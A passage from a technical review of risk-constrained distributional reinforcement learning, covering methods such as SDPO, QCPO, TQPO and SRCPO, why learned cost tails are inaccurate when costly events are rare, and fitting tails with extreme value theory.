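Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, allow any differentiable or subdifferentiable function of the cost distribution as a constraint, including the mean, CVaR and variance. Their algorithm, SDPO, combines an IQN critic with PPO. Instead of a multiplier, it adds a logarithmic barrier to the policy's objective:

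$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{k}\ln\big(d - \rho(\pi)\big)$$

Here ρ(π) is the chosen risk and k is a hyperparameter; a larger k brings the solution closer to that of the original constrained problem. The barrier falls towards minus infinity as the risk approaches the budget, which pushes the policy away from the budget during training as well as afterwards. But the logarithm is undefined once the risk exceeds the budget, so the method must start from a safe policy and use a critic that does not underestimate the risk.

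Zhang and Weng compute the risk separately for each starting state and average the results. They call this the more cautious choice because the result is an upper bound on the risk of the cost averaged over starting states. However, each episode has only one starting state, so its cost is not such an average. The average of the separate CVaRs is never higher than the CVaR of all episodes pooled together, so it is the more lenient measure.

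### Constraining the probability of exceeding the budget

A constraint on VaR limits how often an episode exceeds the budget:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pr(C > d) \le \alpha$$

A VaR constraint is the right choice when every violation is equally bad, such as the loss of a data packet. It is less suitable when severity matters, because it ignores how far costs exceed the budget. A CVaR constraint at the same α and budget is at least as strict, because CVaR is never lower than VaR.

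*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) introduces an algorithm for this constraint called Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO). The main obstacle is that the standard policy gradient does not apply, because it estimates how a change in the policy affects an expected sum of costs, and a quantile is not an expected sum.

Their solution begins with an approximate Bellman equation for the quantile q(s) at a fixed level:

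$$q(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[m\,(c + \gamma q(s'))\big], \qquad m = \frac{p_{s'}\big((q(s)-c)/\gamma\big)}{\gamma\,p_s(q(s))}$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability density of future cost from state s. The weight m is large when the next state is likely to bring the total cost to exactly q(s). QCPO adds an artificial cost of (m − 1)(c + γq(s′)) to each step, so that the expected sum of real and artificial costs approximates the quantile. It calculates the artificial cost under the previous policy and holds it fixed while PPO makes a small update.

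The weight requires a density, which a finite set of quantiles doesn't provide. QCPO therefore fits a Weibull distribution to the highest predicted quantiles. The Weibull tail probability is exp(−(x/b)^k), and the network learns b and k for each state, so the tail can shrink faster or more slowly than a normal distribution's.

The theory needs strong assumptions. The added-cost result assumes deterministic transitions, but two of the three test tasks choose new goals at random. The theory also requires a cost distribution that increases smoothly from zero, which rules out a policy that has zero cost in most episodes. In addition, m measures how likely the cost is to land on the quantile, not above it, so a move to a state where a very high cost is certain can have the same zero weight as a move to a safe state. The assumptions exclude such jumps by limiting how much the quantile changes in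 one step and requiring a smooth distribution over that range.

Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three tasks based on Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 15, ten training runs per setting, and target violation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. QCPO stayed close to both targets on all three tasks. PPO-Lagrangian kept the mean cost near 15, but about 35% of its episodes exceeded the budget. Gaussian WCSAC met the probability limits on the simplest task and missed them on the other two, although its CVaR constraint should have been stricter. On the simplest task, where both QCPO and Gaussian WCSAC met the limits, QCPO earned more reward. This comparison is weak evidence about VaR versus CVaR because the two methods also differ in their critics and policy updates.

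### Tilted quantile gradients

Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the gradient of the quantile from samples instead of fitting a tail. Their algorithm, TQPO, starts from

$$\nabla q = -\frac{\nabla F(q)}{f(q)}$$

where F(q) is the probability that cost is at most q, and f(q) is the density there. The numerator depends only on which samples have costs above or below q. TQPO tracks q with a running estimate. It drops the denominator, which is hard to estimate but always positive, so the gradient keeps its direction and loses its scale.

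The printed update subtracts a penalty from samples whose cost is at or below the quantile, which would encourage high-cost behaviour. A reimplementation should penalise samples above the quantile instead.

The "tilt" is a separate change to the multiplier. Early in training, the quantile may be 150 when the budget is 15, an excess of 135. Later, even a policy with no cost is only 15 below the budget. The multiplier therefore rises quickly and falls slowly, which can leave the policy too cautious. TQPO uses different learning rates for the two directions:

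$$\eta_+ = \frac{F_q(d) + \delta}{1+\delta}, \qquad \eta_- = \frac{1 - F_q(d) + \delta}{1+\delta}$$

$F_q(d)$ is the estimated probability that the quantile is within the budget, and δ is a small constant. When this probability is 0 and δ = 0.1, the rate for increases is 0.09 and the rate for decreases is 1. The rule reduces overshooting, but it does so by slowing the multiplier's rise when the policy is least safe.

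Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO on the same kinds of task, with a budget of 15 and five training runs per setting. The table gives average return and the share of episodes within the budget.

| Task and target | QCPO return | QCPO within budget | TQPO return | TQPO within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv, 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| SimpleEnv, 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
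| DynamicEnv, 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| DynamicEnv, 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
| GremlinEnv, 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
| GremlinEnv, 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

TQPO achieved higher reward in every setting, but its safety rate was one to three percentage points lower. It fell slightly short of the target in three of the six settings, so the abstract's claim that it "fully meets safety requirements" is slightly overstated.

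Much of the gain came from the tilted multiplier. On DynamicEnv at 95%, the return was 3.5 for QCPO, 5.3 for TQPO without the tilt, and 12.5 for full TQPO. On SimpleEnv, the new gradient mattered more. It raised the return from 2.1 to 10.3, and the tilt raised it further to 14.2. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an optimum, but they assume that the objective is strictly concave in the policy's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. The proof also uses a simpler loss than the PPO loss in the experiments.

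### Turning a spectral constraint into an expected cost

Spectral measures account for severity, but they are nonlinear, which makes it difficult to prove that a constrained algorithm finds the best policy. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, remove the nonlinearity by extending the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. Any spectral measure with suitably bounded weights has the form

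$$\rho_w(C) = \min_g \Big\{\mathbb{E}[g(C)] + \int_0^1 g^*(w(u))\,du\Big\}$$

where g is an increasing convex function and g* is its convex conjugate, the largest value of xy − g(x) over all x. The second term does not depend on the policy. Once g is fixed, the constraint is therefore an ordinary limit on an expected value.

For the measure that combines half the mean with half the CVaR at α = 0.01, the expression to minimise is

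$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[C] + \tfrac12\Big\{\nu + 100\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)_+\big]\Big\}$$

The best threshold ν is 100 for policy A and 1,000 for policy B, which gives the scores of 55 and 505 in the earlier table. A measure with more steps in its weights needs more thresholds.

Their algorithm, SRCPO, divides the problem in two. The inner problem is to train a policy with the thresholds fixed, under the resulting expected-value constraint. As in Bäuerle and Ott's method, the policy's state tracks past cost, here through the accumulated cost and the current discount. The outer problem is to find the best thresholds. Gradient descent could stop at a poor local solution, so SRCPO learns a probability distribution over thresholds and shifts it towards those whose policies earn the most reward within the constraint.

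Kim and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy when the sets of states and actions are finite. The proof for the inner problem requires that at least one policy strictly satisfies the constraints and that the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. Earlier risk-constrained methods guaranteed only local optima. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but in continuous-control tasks SRCPO earned the most reward among the risk-constrained algorithms that met the constraints.

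A smooth set of weights has to become a finite number of steps, M, before SRCPO can use it. The error is at most

$$\frac{C_{\max}\,w(1)}{(1-\gamma)\,M}$$

where C_max is the highest cost per step. With C_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and the power measure at η = 9, this is 1,000/M. Even 100 steps leave a possible error of 10, four times the usual converted budget of 2.5. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound is too loose to set a useful safety margin. It says nothing at all about the Wang transform, whose weights grow without limit.

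Moghimi and Ku use the same kind of formula to maximise a spectral measure of reward, without constraints. Their algorithm calculates the best g directly from the learned return distribution at the starting state, which avoids a computationally intensive search. Successive policies improve a lower bound on the objective, but the final policy is not guaranteed to be optimal.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

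Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with another family of measures that includes CVaR. For a cost X, these have the form

$$\rho(X) = \min_t \big\{t + \mathbb{E}[g(X-t)]\big\}$$

One can think of t as a cost accepted with certainty and g as the penalty on the uncertain remainder. Setting g(x) = max(x, 0)/α gives CVaR, and setting g(x) = exp(x) − 1 gives the entropic risk measure, log E[exp(X)], where X is the random cost.

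Lee and colleagues apply the measure to the cost of individual steps, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action. For a fixed t, the task becomes an ordinary constrained problem with modified rewards and costs, so existing algorithms such as PPO can solve it. Their method alternates between training the policy and updating t and the multipliers.

They prove that the Lagrangian version has the same optimum as the constrained problem if a strictly feasible policy exists for every t in a region around the best value. With a neural network policy, the gap between the two optima depends on how closely the network can represent an arbitrary policy. They also prove convergence to an approximately stationary point, where small changes in t give little improvement, but this point may not be the global optimum. Each update requires a nearly optimal policy for the current settings.

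Measuring risk per step makes sense for a quantity such as speed, where a brief extreme can be dangerous. It cannot control the tail of episode cost when each step's cost is either 0 or 1, because the distribution of step costs then depends only on the frequency of violations. At α = 0.1, limiting the CVaR of step cost to 0.1 is the same as limiting violations to 1% of steps. Policies A and B both have violations on exactly 1% of steps in thousand-step episodes, so before discounting, every per-step risk measure gives them the same value.

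The navigation experiments used such binary costs. The agent had zero cost on all four tasks, while unconstrained PPO had costs between 38 and 207. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on the button task and from 21.9 to 13.6 on the goal task, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on the push task. These figures average only the last ten episodes. A window that short would usually miss policy B's costly episodes, so the zeros are weak evidence about rare failures. In the velocity tasks, where the constraint used the robot's actual speed, the learned t matched the start of the upper tail over 100 test episodes, as the theory predicts for CVaR.

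### Evidence that the choice matters

The clearest direct comparison of risk measures applies them to reward rather than cost. Dabney and colleagues changed only the weighting used to choose actions on six Atari games and scored every agent by its mean return. Two cautious versions did much better than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious of them, CVaR at 0.1, lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking Wang transform did significantly worse than the risk-neutral version on three games, and the prospect weighting made almost no difference. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may help an agent survive longer, which often raises its score, so the gains need not come from a preference for low variance itself.

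*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the same agent under risk-sensitive and risk-neutral constraints, averaging each training run's results over 1,000 test episodes, and reports a benefit from risk sensitivity. It also notes that earlier risk-sensitive methods improved results on benchmarks that score only mean cost. A better benchmark score can therefore come from general caution or easier training, and does not show that one tail measure suits a task better than another.

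*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole cost distributions for language models, using a stochastic-dominance constraint intended to control spectral risks generally. A related rule would require a policy's CVaR to be no higher than a reference policy's at every α. Since every spectral measure is an average of CVaRs, the policy would then be at least as safe as the reference under all of them. The designer would not have to choose a measure, but would need a trustworthy reference and accurate estimates far into the tail.

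## How accurate learned tails are when costly events are rare

Every constraint on the tail relies on the critic's estimate of it, but the critic has the least data there because costly events are rare. The number of quantiles limits what the critic can represent. Its estimates can also be wrong because it learns partly from its own predictions and trains on data from a policy that changes in response to those estimates.

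### What a limited number of quantiles can show

The highest level in a critic with 32 evenly spaced quantiles is 0.984, so even a perfect fit misses the 1% of episodes in which policy B incurs a cost of 1,000. The critic therefore estimates CVaR at α = 0.1 as 0 instead of 100 and cannot distinguish policy B from a policy that never incurs a cost.

For policy A, which costs 100 in 10% of episodes, the three highest of the 32 quantiles are 100 and the rest are zero. The worst tenth is 3.2 quantiles, so the estimate depends on how 3.2 is rounded. Averaging the top three gives the correct CVaR of 100, and averaging the top four gives 75. The table instead includes the fourth at one-fifth weight, which gives 94.

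| Number of quantiles | Highest level | CVaR of policy A at 0.1 (true value 100) | CVaR of policy B at 0.1 (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.950 | 100 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.984 | 94 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.990 | 98 | 196 |
| 64 | 0.992 | 94 | 156 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 100 | 100 |

The estimate for policy B jumps from 0 to 196 once the highest level passes 0.99, because the top quantile then represents about 2% of episodes instead of 1%. In general, m evenly spaced quantiles entirely miss a high cost whose probability is below 1/(2m).

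Missing a rare event can distort the estimated mean as well as the tail. In an example from the 2019 paper by Rowland and colleagues, an agent estimates m quantiles for each of two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/(4m), and the second always gives 1/(8m). The first is twice as good on average, but all its quantiles are zero, so the agent picks the second. If these were costs instead of rewards, the agent would pick the first action, although its average cost is twice as high.

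An implicit quantile network (IQN) has no highest quantile level, but it has to fit policy B's jump from 0 to 1,000 at level 0.99 with a smooth function. The finest of its 64 cosine features takes about 0.016 to go from peak to trough, which is wider than the 0.01 interval above the jump. Later layers can sharpen the jump, but few training levels fall above 0.99. If each update draws eight levels, 92% of updates include none in that range.

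### How Bellman updates lose rare costs

A critic usually fits its quantiles to targets built from its own quantiles at the next state, rather than to the costs of complete episodes. Every update therefore rounds the cost distribution to a fixed number of quantiles again.

In an earlier example, a policy had a cost of 1 at each step with probability 0.0125, independently of everything else, and a Gaussian critic estimated its CVaR at just over the converted budget. If a critic with 32 fixed quantiles starts from zero on the same policy, its targets are 0 with probability 0.9875 and 1 otherwise. The highest quantile level is 0.984, so the target quantile is 0 at every level and the update leaves all the critic's quantiles at zero. Other starting values shrink towards zero as the updates continue. The critic therefore predicts no cost for a policy that averages 12.5 violations per episode.

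If 32 quantiles were fitted directly to the discounted costs of complete episodes, nearly all of them would be positive, so the cost disappears through repeated rounding. The critic needs more than 40 quantiles to register any cost. Using the Huber loss would also let it register some of the cost, because that loss depends partly on the size of an error. The example is also harsh because nothing in the state indicates that a violation is coming. When a robot can sense a hazard ahead, the probability of a violation is much higher in the states just before it happens, and the critic can represent that.

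Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that this kind of learning converges for a fixed policy and a finite set of states. It converges to quantiles that reproduce themselves under the rounded update, which generally differ from the true ones. The average error over all quantiles is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{2m(1-\gamma)}$$

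where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest possible discounted totals. With step costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 5,000/m. For 32 quantiles it is 156, which is more than the highest possible cost-return of 100, so the bound says nothing. Bringing it down to the converted budget of 2.5 would take 2,000 quantiles. If the whole error fell in the worst tenth, the same guarantee for CVaR at α = 0.1 would take 20,000.

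Actual errors are often much smaller, especially when little is random. If everything after the first k steps is deterministic, the bound is multiplied by 1 − γ^k, which is about 0.1 for k = 10. Soft actor-critic doesn't benefit much from this during training, because its policy samples actions randomly throughout the episode.

Learned tails can also be too high. Rowland and colleagues describe a process that moves between two states, with rewards of 2 and −1, at γ = 0.9. With two quantiles per state, the target for the upper quantile at the first state is computed from that quantile's own value, as if the process never left the state. The quantile settles at 20, the highest conceivable return, so the critic gives half of the probability to a value that the process almost surely never reaches. With 100 quantiles the overall fit is very close, but one quantile is still at 20. A cost critic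 with 100 quantiles would estimate CVaR at α = 0.01 from its top quantile alone, so a good average fit is weak evidence that the extreme tail is accurate.

Adding quantiles does not reduce every error. In another example from the 2019 paper, the learned median at one state is wrong by γ no matter how many quantiles the critic has. Each possible next state has a different outcome with a probability just too small for its quantiles to represent, but together these outcomes determine the median at the preceding state.

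A different error arises if an algorithm averages the quantiles of the possible next states level by level. Suppose the next state has a certain cost of 100 in 10% of cases and no cost in the rest. The average is 10 at every level, so the mean is right but the tail is lost. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues (2021) found in basic experiments that this approximation keeps the mean but can distort higher moments, such as the variance. They say that QR-DQN, IQN and FQF use it. That looks wrong for the standard quantile loss, which compares each prediction with next-state quantiles at all levels and so trains predictions toward the quantiles of the mixture. It is true of an implementation that compares only matching levels.

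### How much data the tail needs

One million training steps make 1,000 full-length episodes. An event that happens in one episode in a thousand will appear once on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. A single bad episode may add hundreds of costly transitions to the replay buffer, but they all come from the same accident.

For policy B, 1,000 episodes contain about ten bad ones on average. The true 0.995 quantile of cost is 1,000, but the estimate from the data is 0 if five or fewer episodes are bad, which happens about 7% of the time.

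When cost varies continuously, a standard formula gives the sampling error of a quantile. NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, use it to explain why quantile regression struggles with rare events. With N independent outcomes, the variance of the estimate at level τ is approximately

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{N f(q_\tau)^2}$$

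where f(q_τ) is the probability density at the true quantile. The numerator shrinks towards the ends of the distribution, but the density usually shrinks faster. For an exponential cost with a mean of 10 and N = 1,000, the standard error is 0.3 at the median, 1.4 at level 0.95, 3.1 at level 0.99 and 10 at level 0.999.

More quantiles improve the resolution but don't add data. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) bounds the sampling error of the worst quantile. With m quantiles and n samples of each state-action pair, the bound scales as √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Keeping the same bound with four times as many quantiles would therefore take four times as much data.

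CVaR is less sensitive to sampling error than a single extreme quantile because it averages over several quantiles. Cheng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the root mean square sampling error across all quantiles shrinks as 1/√n, independently of the number of quantiles m. This holds even if the reward density falls to zero at both ends of its range. The CVaR bound from Keswani and colleagues depends on this root mean square error, so adding quantiles need not increase CVaR's sampling error at a given α. This argument doesn't cover a constraint on VaR at an extreme level, which depends on a single quantile.

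Learning from one transition at a time is also slow in the tail. For policy B, the prediction at level 0.995 should rise to 1,000. While it is too low, it moves up by 0.995 of a step in 1% of updates and down by 0.005 of a step in the rest, so it rises by an average of 0.005 of a step per update. A median that starts below every outcome rises 100 times as fast. A larger cost doesn't speed up learning, because the gradient of the quantile loss depends only on whether the outcome is above or below the prediction.

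Extreme quantiles also have less noise, which partly compensates for the weak pull. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* to show that with well-chosen step sizes, the worst quantile's error after T updates shrinks as √(m/T), again apart from logarithmic factors. With a constant step size, the error stops shrinking at a level proportional to the square root of the step size.

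All three 2026 results assume a fixed policy, a finite set of states, and a simulator that samples every state equally often. They also require rewards with a continuous density. Costs that are always 0 or 1 violate this requirement, as do the gaps in the cost distributions of policies A and B. The rates are best read as what quantile learning can achieve under good conditions.

### Feedback from a safer policy

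The tail becomes harder to learn as training makes bad episodes rarer. Suppose the replay buffer holds the last million steps, and training reduces the share of bad episodes from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. The number of bad episodes in the buffer falls from about 100 to 10 and then to one. Once the last one drops out, no stored transition supports a high cost estimate. The network may keep predicting high costs for a while by generalising from similar states. If the estimate falls, the multiplier falls with it, and the policy can drift back towards dangerous behaviour until accidents supply new data.

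A larger replay buffer keeps accidents for longer. Old transitions are still valid examples of how the environment responds to an action, and WCSAC draws a new next action from the current policy for each one. But these transitions start from states that earlier policies visited, so the critic may predict costs well near the old accidents but poorly in situations where the current policy can fail.

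The actor also favors actions whose CVaR the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true CVaR of 5, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 3.5 on average. The actor tends to choose that action, so the critic underestimates the policy's CVaR even though its errors average zero across all actions. New experience corrects this quickly when costs are common, but a rare cost may take hundreds of episodes to show up.

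Li and colleagues' exploration method limits how far the agent may move towards higher predicted cost. They acknowledge that it doesn't effectively control the cost incurred during data collection when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

### Randomness and ignorance

A critic can predict a wide distribution because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the critic has had too little relevant training data (epistemic uncertainty). If a fair coin flip sets the cost at 0 or 100, the spread remains however much data the critic is trained on. The cost of entering a room may be perfectly predictable, but if the agent has never entered it, the critic has no data from which to predict that cost.

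Yang and colleagues define their constraint in terms of randomness in the environment and the policy. Minimizing the quantile loss estimates this same randomness, since the minimum is at the quantiles of the outcomes. The loss has no term that widens the distribution where data are missing, so in an unfamiliar state a single quantile critic extrapolates and may predict a narrow distribution near zero. Its learned spread also includes approximation and training errors, so it doesn't measure randomness alone.

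A common way to estimate uncertainty from limited data is to train several critics and measure how much their estimates differ. For each quantile, Li and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ across their cost critics. They use μ − βσ, where β sets the size of the adjustment, to guide exploration towards actions whose cost might be low. A cautious constraint would need μ + βσ instead, which raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.

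Disagreement among critics can't reveal an event that none of them has seen. If the buffer contains no accident, five critics trained on it can all predict zero cost. Training them on separate buffers would make such false agreement less likely, but would leave each critic with less data. Starting them from high cost estimates would also help, but would make the policy more cautious everywhere.

### Oversampling costly transitions

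An obvious response to scarce tail data is to draw costly transitions from the buffer more often than their share. If outcomes with probability p are k times as likely to be drawn, their apparent probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

Drawing policy B's bad outcomes ten times as often raises their apparent probability from 1% to 9.2%. The estimated mean rises from 10 to 92, and CVaR at α = 0.1 rises from 100 to 917. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but it would make the agent give up reward to avoid a risk that is mostly an artefact of the sampling.

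The standard correction is to multiply each transition's loss by its true probability divided by its sampling probability. Bad outcomes get a weight of about 0.11 and the others a weight of 1.09, which restores the correct average update. Tenfold oversampling with this correction reduces the variance of a single update to the 0.995 quantile by a factor of about nine while the prediction lies between 0 and 1,000.

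A correction is necessary when the probability of drawing a transition depends on what happened after the action, because the critic then trains on next states in the wrong proportions. Sampling by the cost of the whole episode has this problem, and so does sampling by immediate cost when the simulator calculates that cost after the robot has moved. If the probability depends only on the transition's state and action, the proportions stay right and the critic simply trains more on some state-action pairs. The actor and the multiplier should also keep using ordinary batches. WCSAC's multiplier responds to the average predicted risk over the batch, so a batch full of dangerous states would raise the multiplier even with a perfect critic.

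Oversampling only transitions with an immediate cost may miss the most important ones, because the decision that leads to a collision can come 50 steps earlier and have zero cost itself. Replaying whole high-cost episodes would include that decision, but the network could then overfit to a handful of accidents.

For financial hedging, *EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) adds artificial samples from a fitted generalized Pareto tail to the critic's targets. It cites evidence that quantile regression tends to under-cover in the extremes, which for costs would mean that outcomes exceed the predicted 0.99-quantile more than 1% of the time. It adds samples rather than quantiles because extra quantiles add parameters, computation and a risk of overfitting. How well the artificial samples fill gaps in the data depends on how well the fitted tail describes events the agent hasn't seen.

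### Testing a critic against rollouts

The average cost of a trained policy doesn't show whether its critic was accurate, since a policy can be safe despite bad estimates. A direct test compares the predicted quantiles with simulated outcomes:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, and save simulator states from many points in many episodes, including points shortly before costly events.
2. Restart the simulator from a saved state with a new random seed, force the action under test, and then follow the policy. Record the discounted cost, and repeat many times.
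3. For each level τ, compare the predicted quantile with the outcomes. The share of outcomes below the prediction should be at most τ, and the share at or below it should be at least τ, allowing for sampling error.
4. Compare the predicted CVaR with the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes.

The third step uses a two-sided check because many costs are exactly zero. Policy B's true 0.95-quantile is 0, and only 1% of episodes exceed it, so a simpler test that required 5% to exceed it would reject a correct prediction.

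The fourth step takes a lot of simulation. With 2,000 rollouts of policy B, the measured CVaR at α = 0.1 has a standard error of about 22 when the true value is 100. Reducing the standard error to 10 takes about 10,000 rollouts. At 1,000 steps each, that is 10 million steps for one state and action, more than twice the 4.5 million that Yang and colleagues used to train an agent on PointGoal.

Tests that compare learned return distributions with true ones exist mainly for rewards. In 2019, Rowland and colleagues used 1,000 rollouts to estimate the true return distribution on a 15-state chain, where each move forward had a 5% chance of sending the agent back to the start. The standard method of learning Huber quantiles had large errors. The researchers greatly reduced these errors by adapting their correction for expectiles to Huber quantiles.

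The most thorough test so far, *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026), audited 33 agents on three simplified Atari games. The agents used QR-DQN, IQN or C51, which learns probabilities for a fixed set of returns. In each audited state, Prasad ran 2,000 rollouts of each of the two actions with the highest predicted mean returns, then measured how much the two return distributions differed beyond the difference in their means. This gap is positive only if neither action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, in which case a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one might choose differently.

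Most of the large predicted gaps were false. For QR-DQN, the rollouts refuted 84%, 84% and 66% of the top 2% of predicted gaps on the three games, and confirmed none of the 735 gaps tested. The correlation between predicted and measured gaps was close to zero. After the predictions were randomly shuffled among states, the rollouts refuted 81% of the largest gaps, compared with 79% for the real predictions. Ensembles, recalibration and risk-sensitive training did not fix the problem.

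Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying the simulator also copied its random number generator, so all rollouts from a snapshot were identical and all risk appeared to be false. In the second, Prasad used only 200 rollouts and a fixed threshold of 0.05. Two samples of that size from the same distribution can easily differ by 0.2, so two-thirds of the predicted gaps were "confirmed" by noise alone. The final version compared each gap with the gap between two halves of the same action's rollouts.

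The audit can detect real risk. In a ten-step corridor where the agent chose between a fixed reward and a fair gamble with the same mean, the audit confirmed 97% of the predicted gaps, and their correlation with the true gaps was 0.92. Quantile learning can therefore estimate risk accurately when the gambles are frequent and visible in the state.

The result is a reason for caution about cost critics, but it doesn't measure how accurate their learned tails are. The three games contained almost no real trade-offs in risk between the top two actions, so the audit mostly measured false alarms. The main danger for a cost constraint is a tail that the critic misses. The audit also compared actions with each other, whereas a multiplier depends on the absolute level of CVaR. The corridor's gambles were even bets, so it didn't test whether a critic can learn a large loss that occurs once in 100 episodes.

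## Fitting the tail with extreme value theory

A quantile critic estimates each extreme quantile from the few outcomes near it. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, instead describes the whole upper tail with a two-parameter curve. The curve is fitted to moderately high costs and extends to costs that few or no episodes have reached. Several reinforcement learning systems use this method, and one, EVO, applies it to a cost constraint.

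### The generalized Pareto distribution

Choose a threshold u and, for each episode whose cost C is above it, record the excess Y = C − u. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes the distribution of Y as u rises towards the highest possible cost. It has a condition on maxima. After suitable shifting and scaling, the highest of n independent costs must settle into a stable distribution as n grows, and that distribution must not sit on a single value. The excesses then approach a generalized Pareto distribution:

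$$\Pr(Y \le y) = 1 - \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ is the scale parameter, not a standard deviation, and ξ is the shape parameter. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, explain how the sign of ξ determines the type of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large costs remain fairly likely. If ξ = 0, the distribution is exponential, 1 − exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, costs cannot exceed u − σ/ξ. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean and CVaR are both infinite.

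Fitting this distribution to observed excesses is called the peaks-over-threshold method. With k excesses, maximum likelihood chooses the ξ and σ that maximise

$$-k\log\sigma - \Big(1+\frac1\xi\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\Big(1+\frac{\xi Y_i}{\sigma}\Big)$$

A simpler fit matches the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses:

$$\hat\xi = \frac12\Big(1-\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\Big), \qquad \hat\sigma = \bar Y\,(1-\hat\xi)$$

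This version can never give a shape of 0.5 or more, because the variance of the distribution is infinite there.

Let p_u be the share of episodes above the threshold. The probability of a cost above u + y is then p_u(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to α gives the extreme quantile:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\Big(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

The excesses over this higher point have the same shape, and their scale is σ + ξ(VaR_α − u). Their mean is the scale divided by 1 − ξ, so

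$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{\sigma + \xi\,(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - u)}{1-\xi}$$

Both formulas require α to be no larger than p_u, and the second requires ξ below 1.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes have costs above 20, and the excesses over 20 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 12.9. Then p_u = 0.05, and matching moments gives ξ = 0.2 and σ = 8. At α = 0.001, the ratio p_u/α is 50, and 50^0.2 = 2.187. VaR is therefore 20 + 40 × 1.187 = 67.5, and CVaR is 67.5 + (8 + 0.2 × 47.5)/0.8 = 89.3. Without the fit, the CVaR estimate would be the cost of the worst episode.

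### A policy gradient from fitted episode costs

The most direct use of the method is to fit the total costs of complete episodes. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) does this in the POTPG algorithm, which minimises CVaR and has no separate reward or critic. In each iteration, POTPG runs a batch of episodes, picks a threshold, fits the tail and computes CVaR from the formula. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, reruns the batch with the same random seed and threshold, and uses the difference in CVaR to estimate the gradient for that parameter.

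If the threshold is too low, the fit includes costs that don't follow the limiting distribution, but raising it leaves fewer excesses to fit. POTPG tests 20 candidates between the 79th and 98th percentiles of cost and looks for the lowest one above which the fit remains acceptable. If none passes, it averages the worst observed costs instead. It also rejects fits with a shape above 0.9, because CVaR diverges as the shape approaches 1.

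The first experiment had a single policy parameter, and costs followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly. With α = 0.002 and 2,000 episodes per iteration, plain averaging relied on four episodes. Over 50 runs, POTPG approached the best parameter faster at all three shapes tested (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), with the largest lead for the heaviest tail. This is the ideal case for POTPG because the fitted curve has the right form at any threshold.

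In the second, more realistic experiment, a bank has sold a call option and must decide how much of one kind of price risk to hedge when hedging is expensive. Davar and colleagues first simulated a million price paths for each of several hedge ratios and found that the best ratio was 0.599, with a CVaR of 40.4 at α = 0.001. Over 100 runs, POTPG's errors were much smaller than those of plain averaging, especially with 1,000 paths per iteration, when plain averaging uses only one of them. Neither method converged to the true optimum, because both estimates of CVaR are biased in finite samples.

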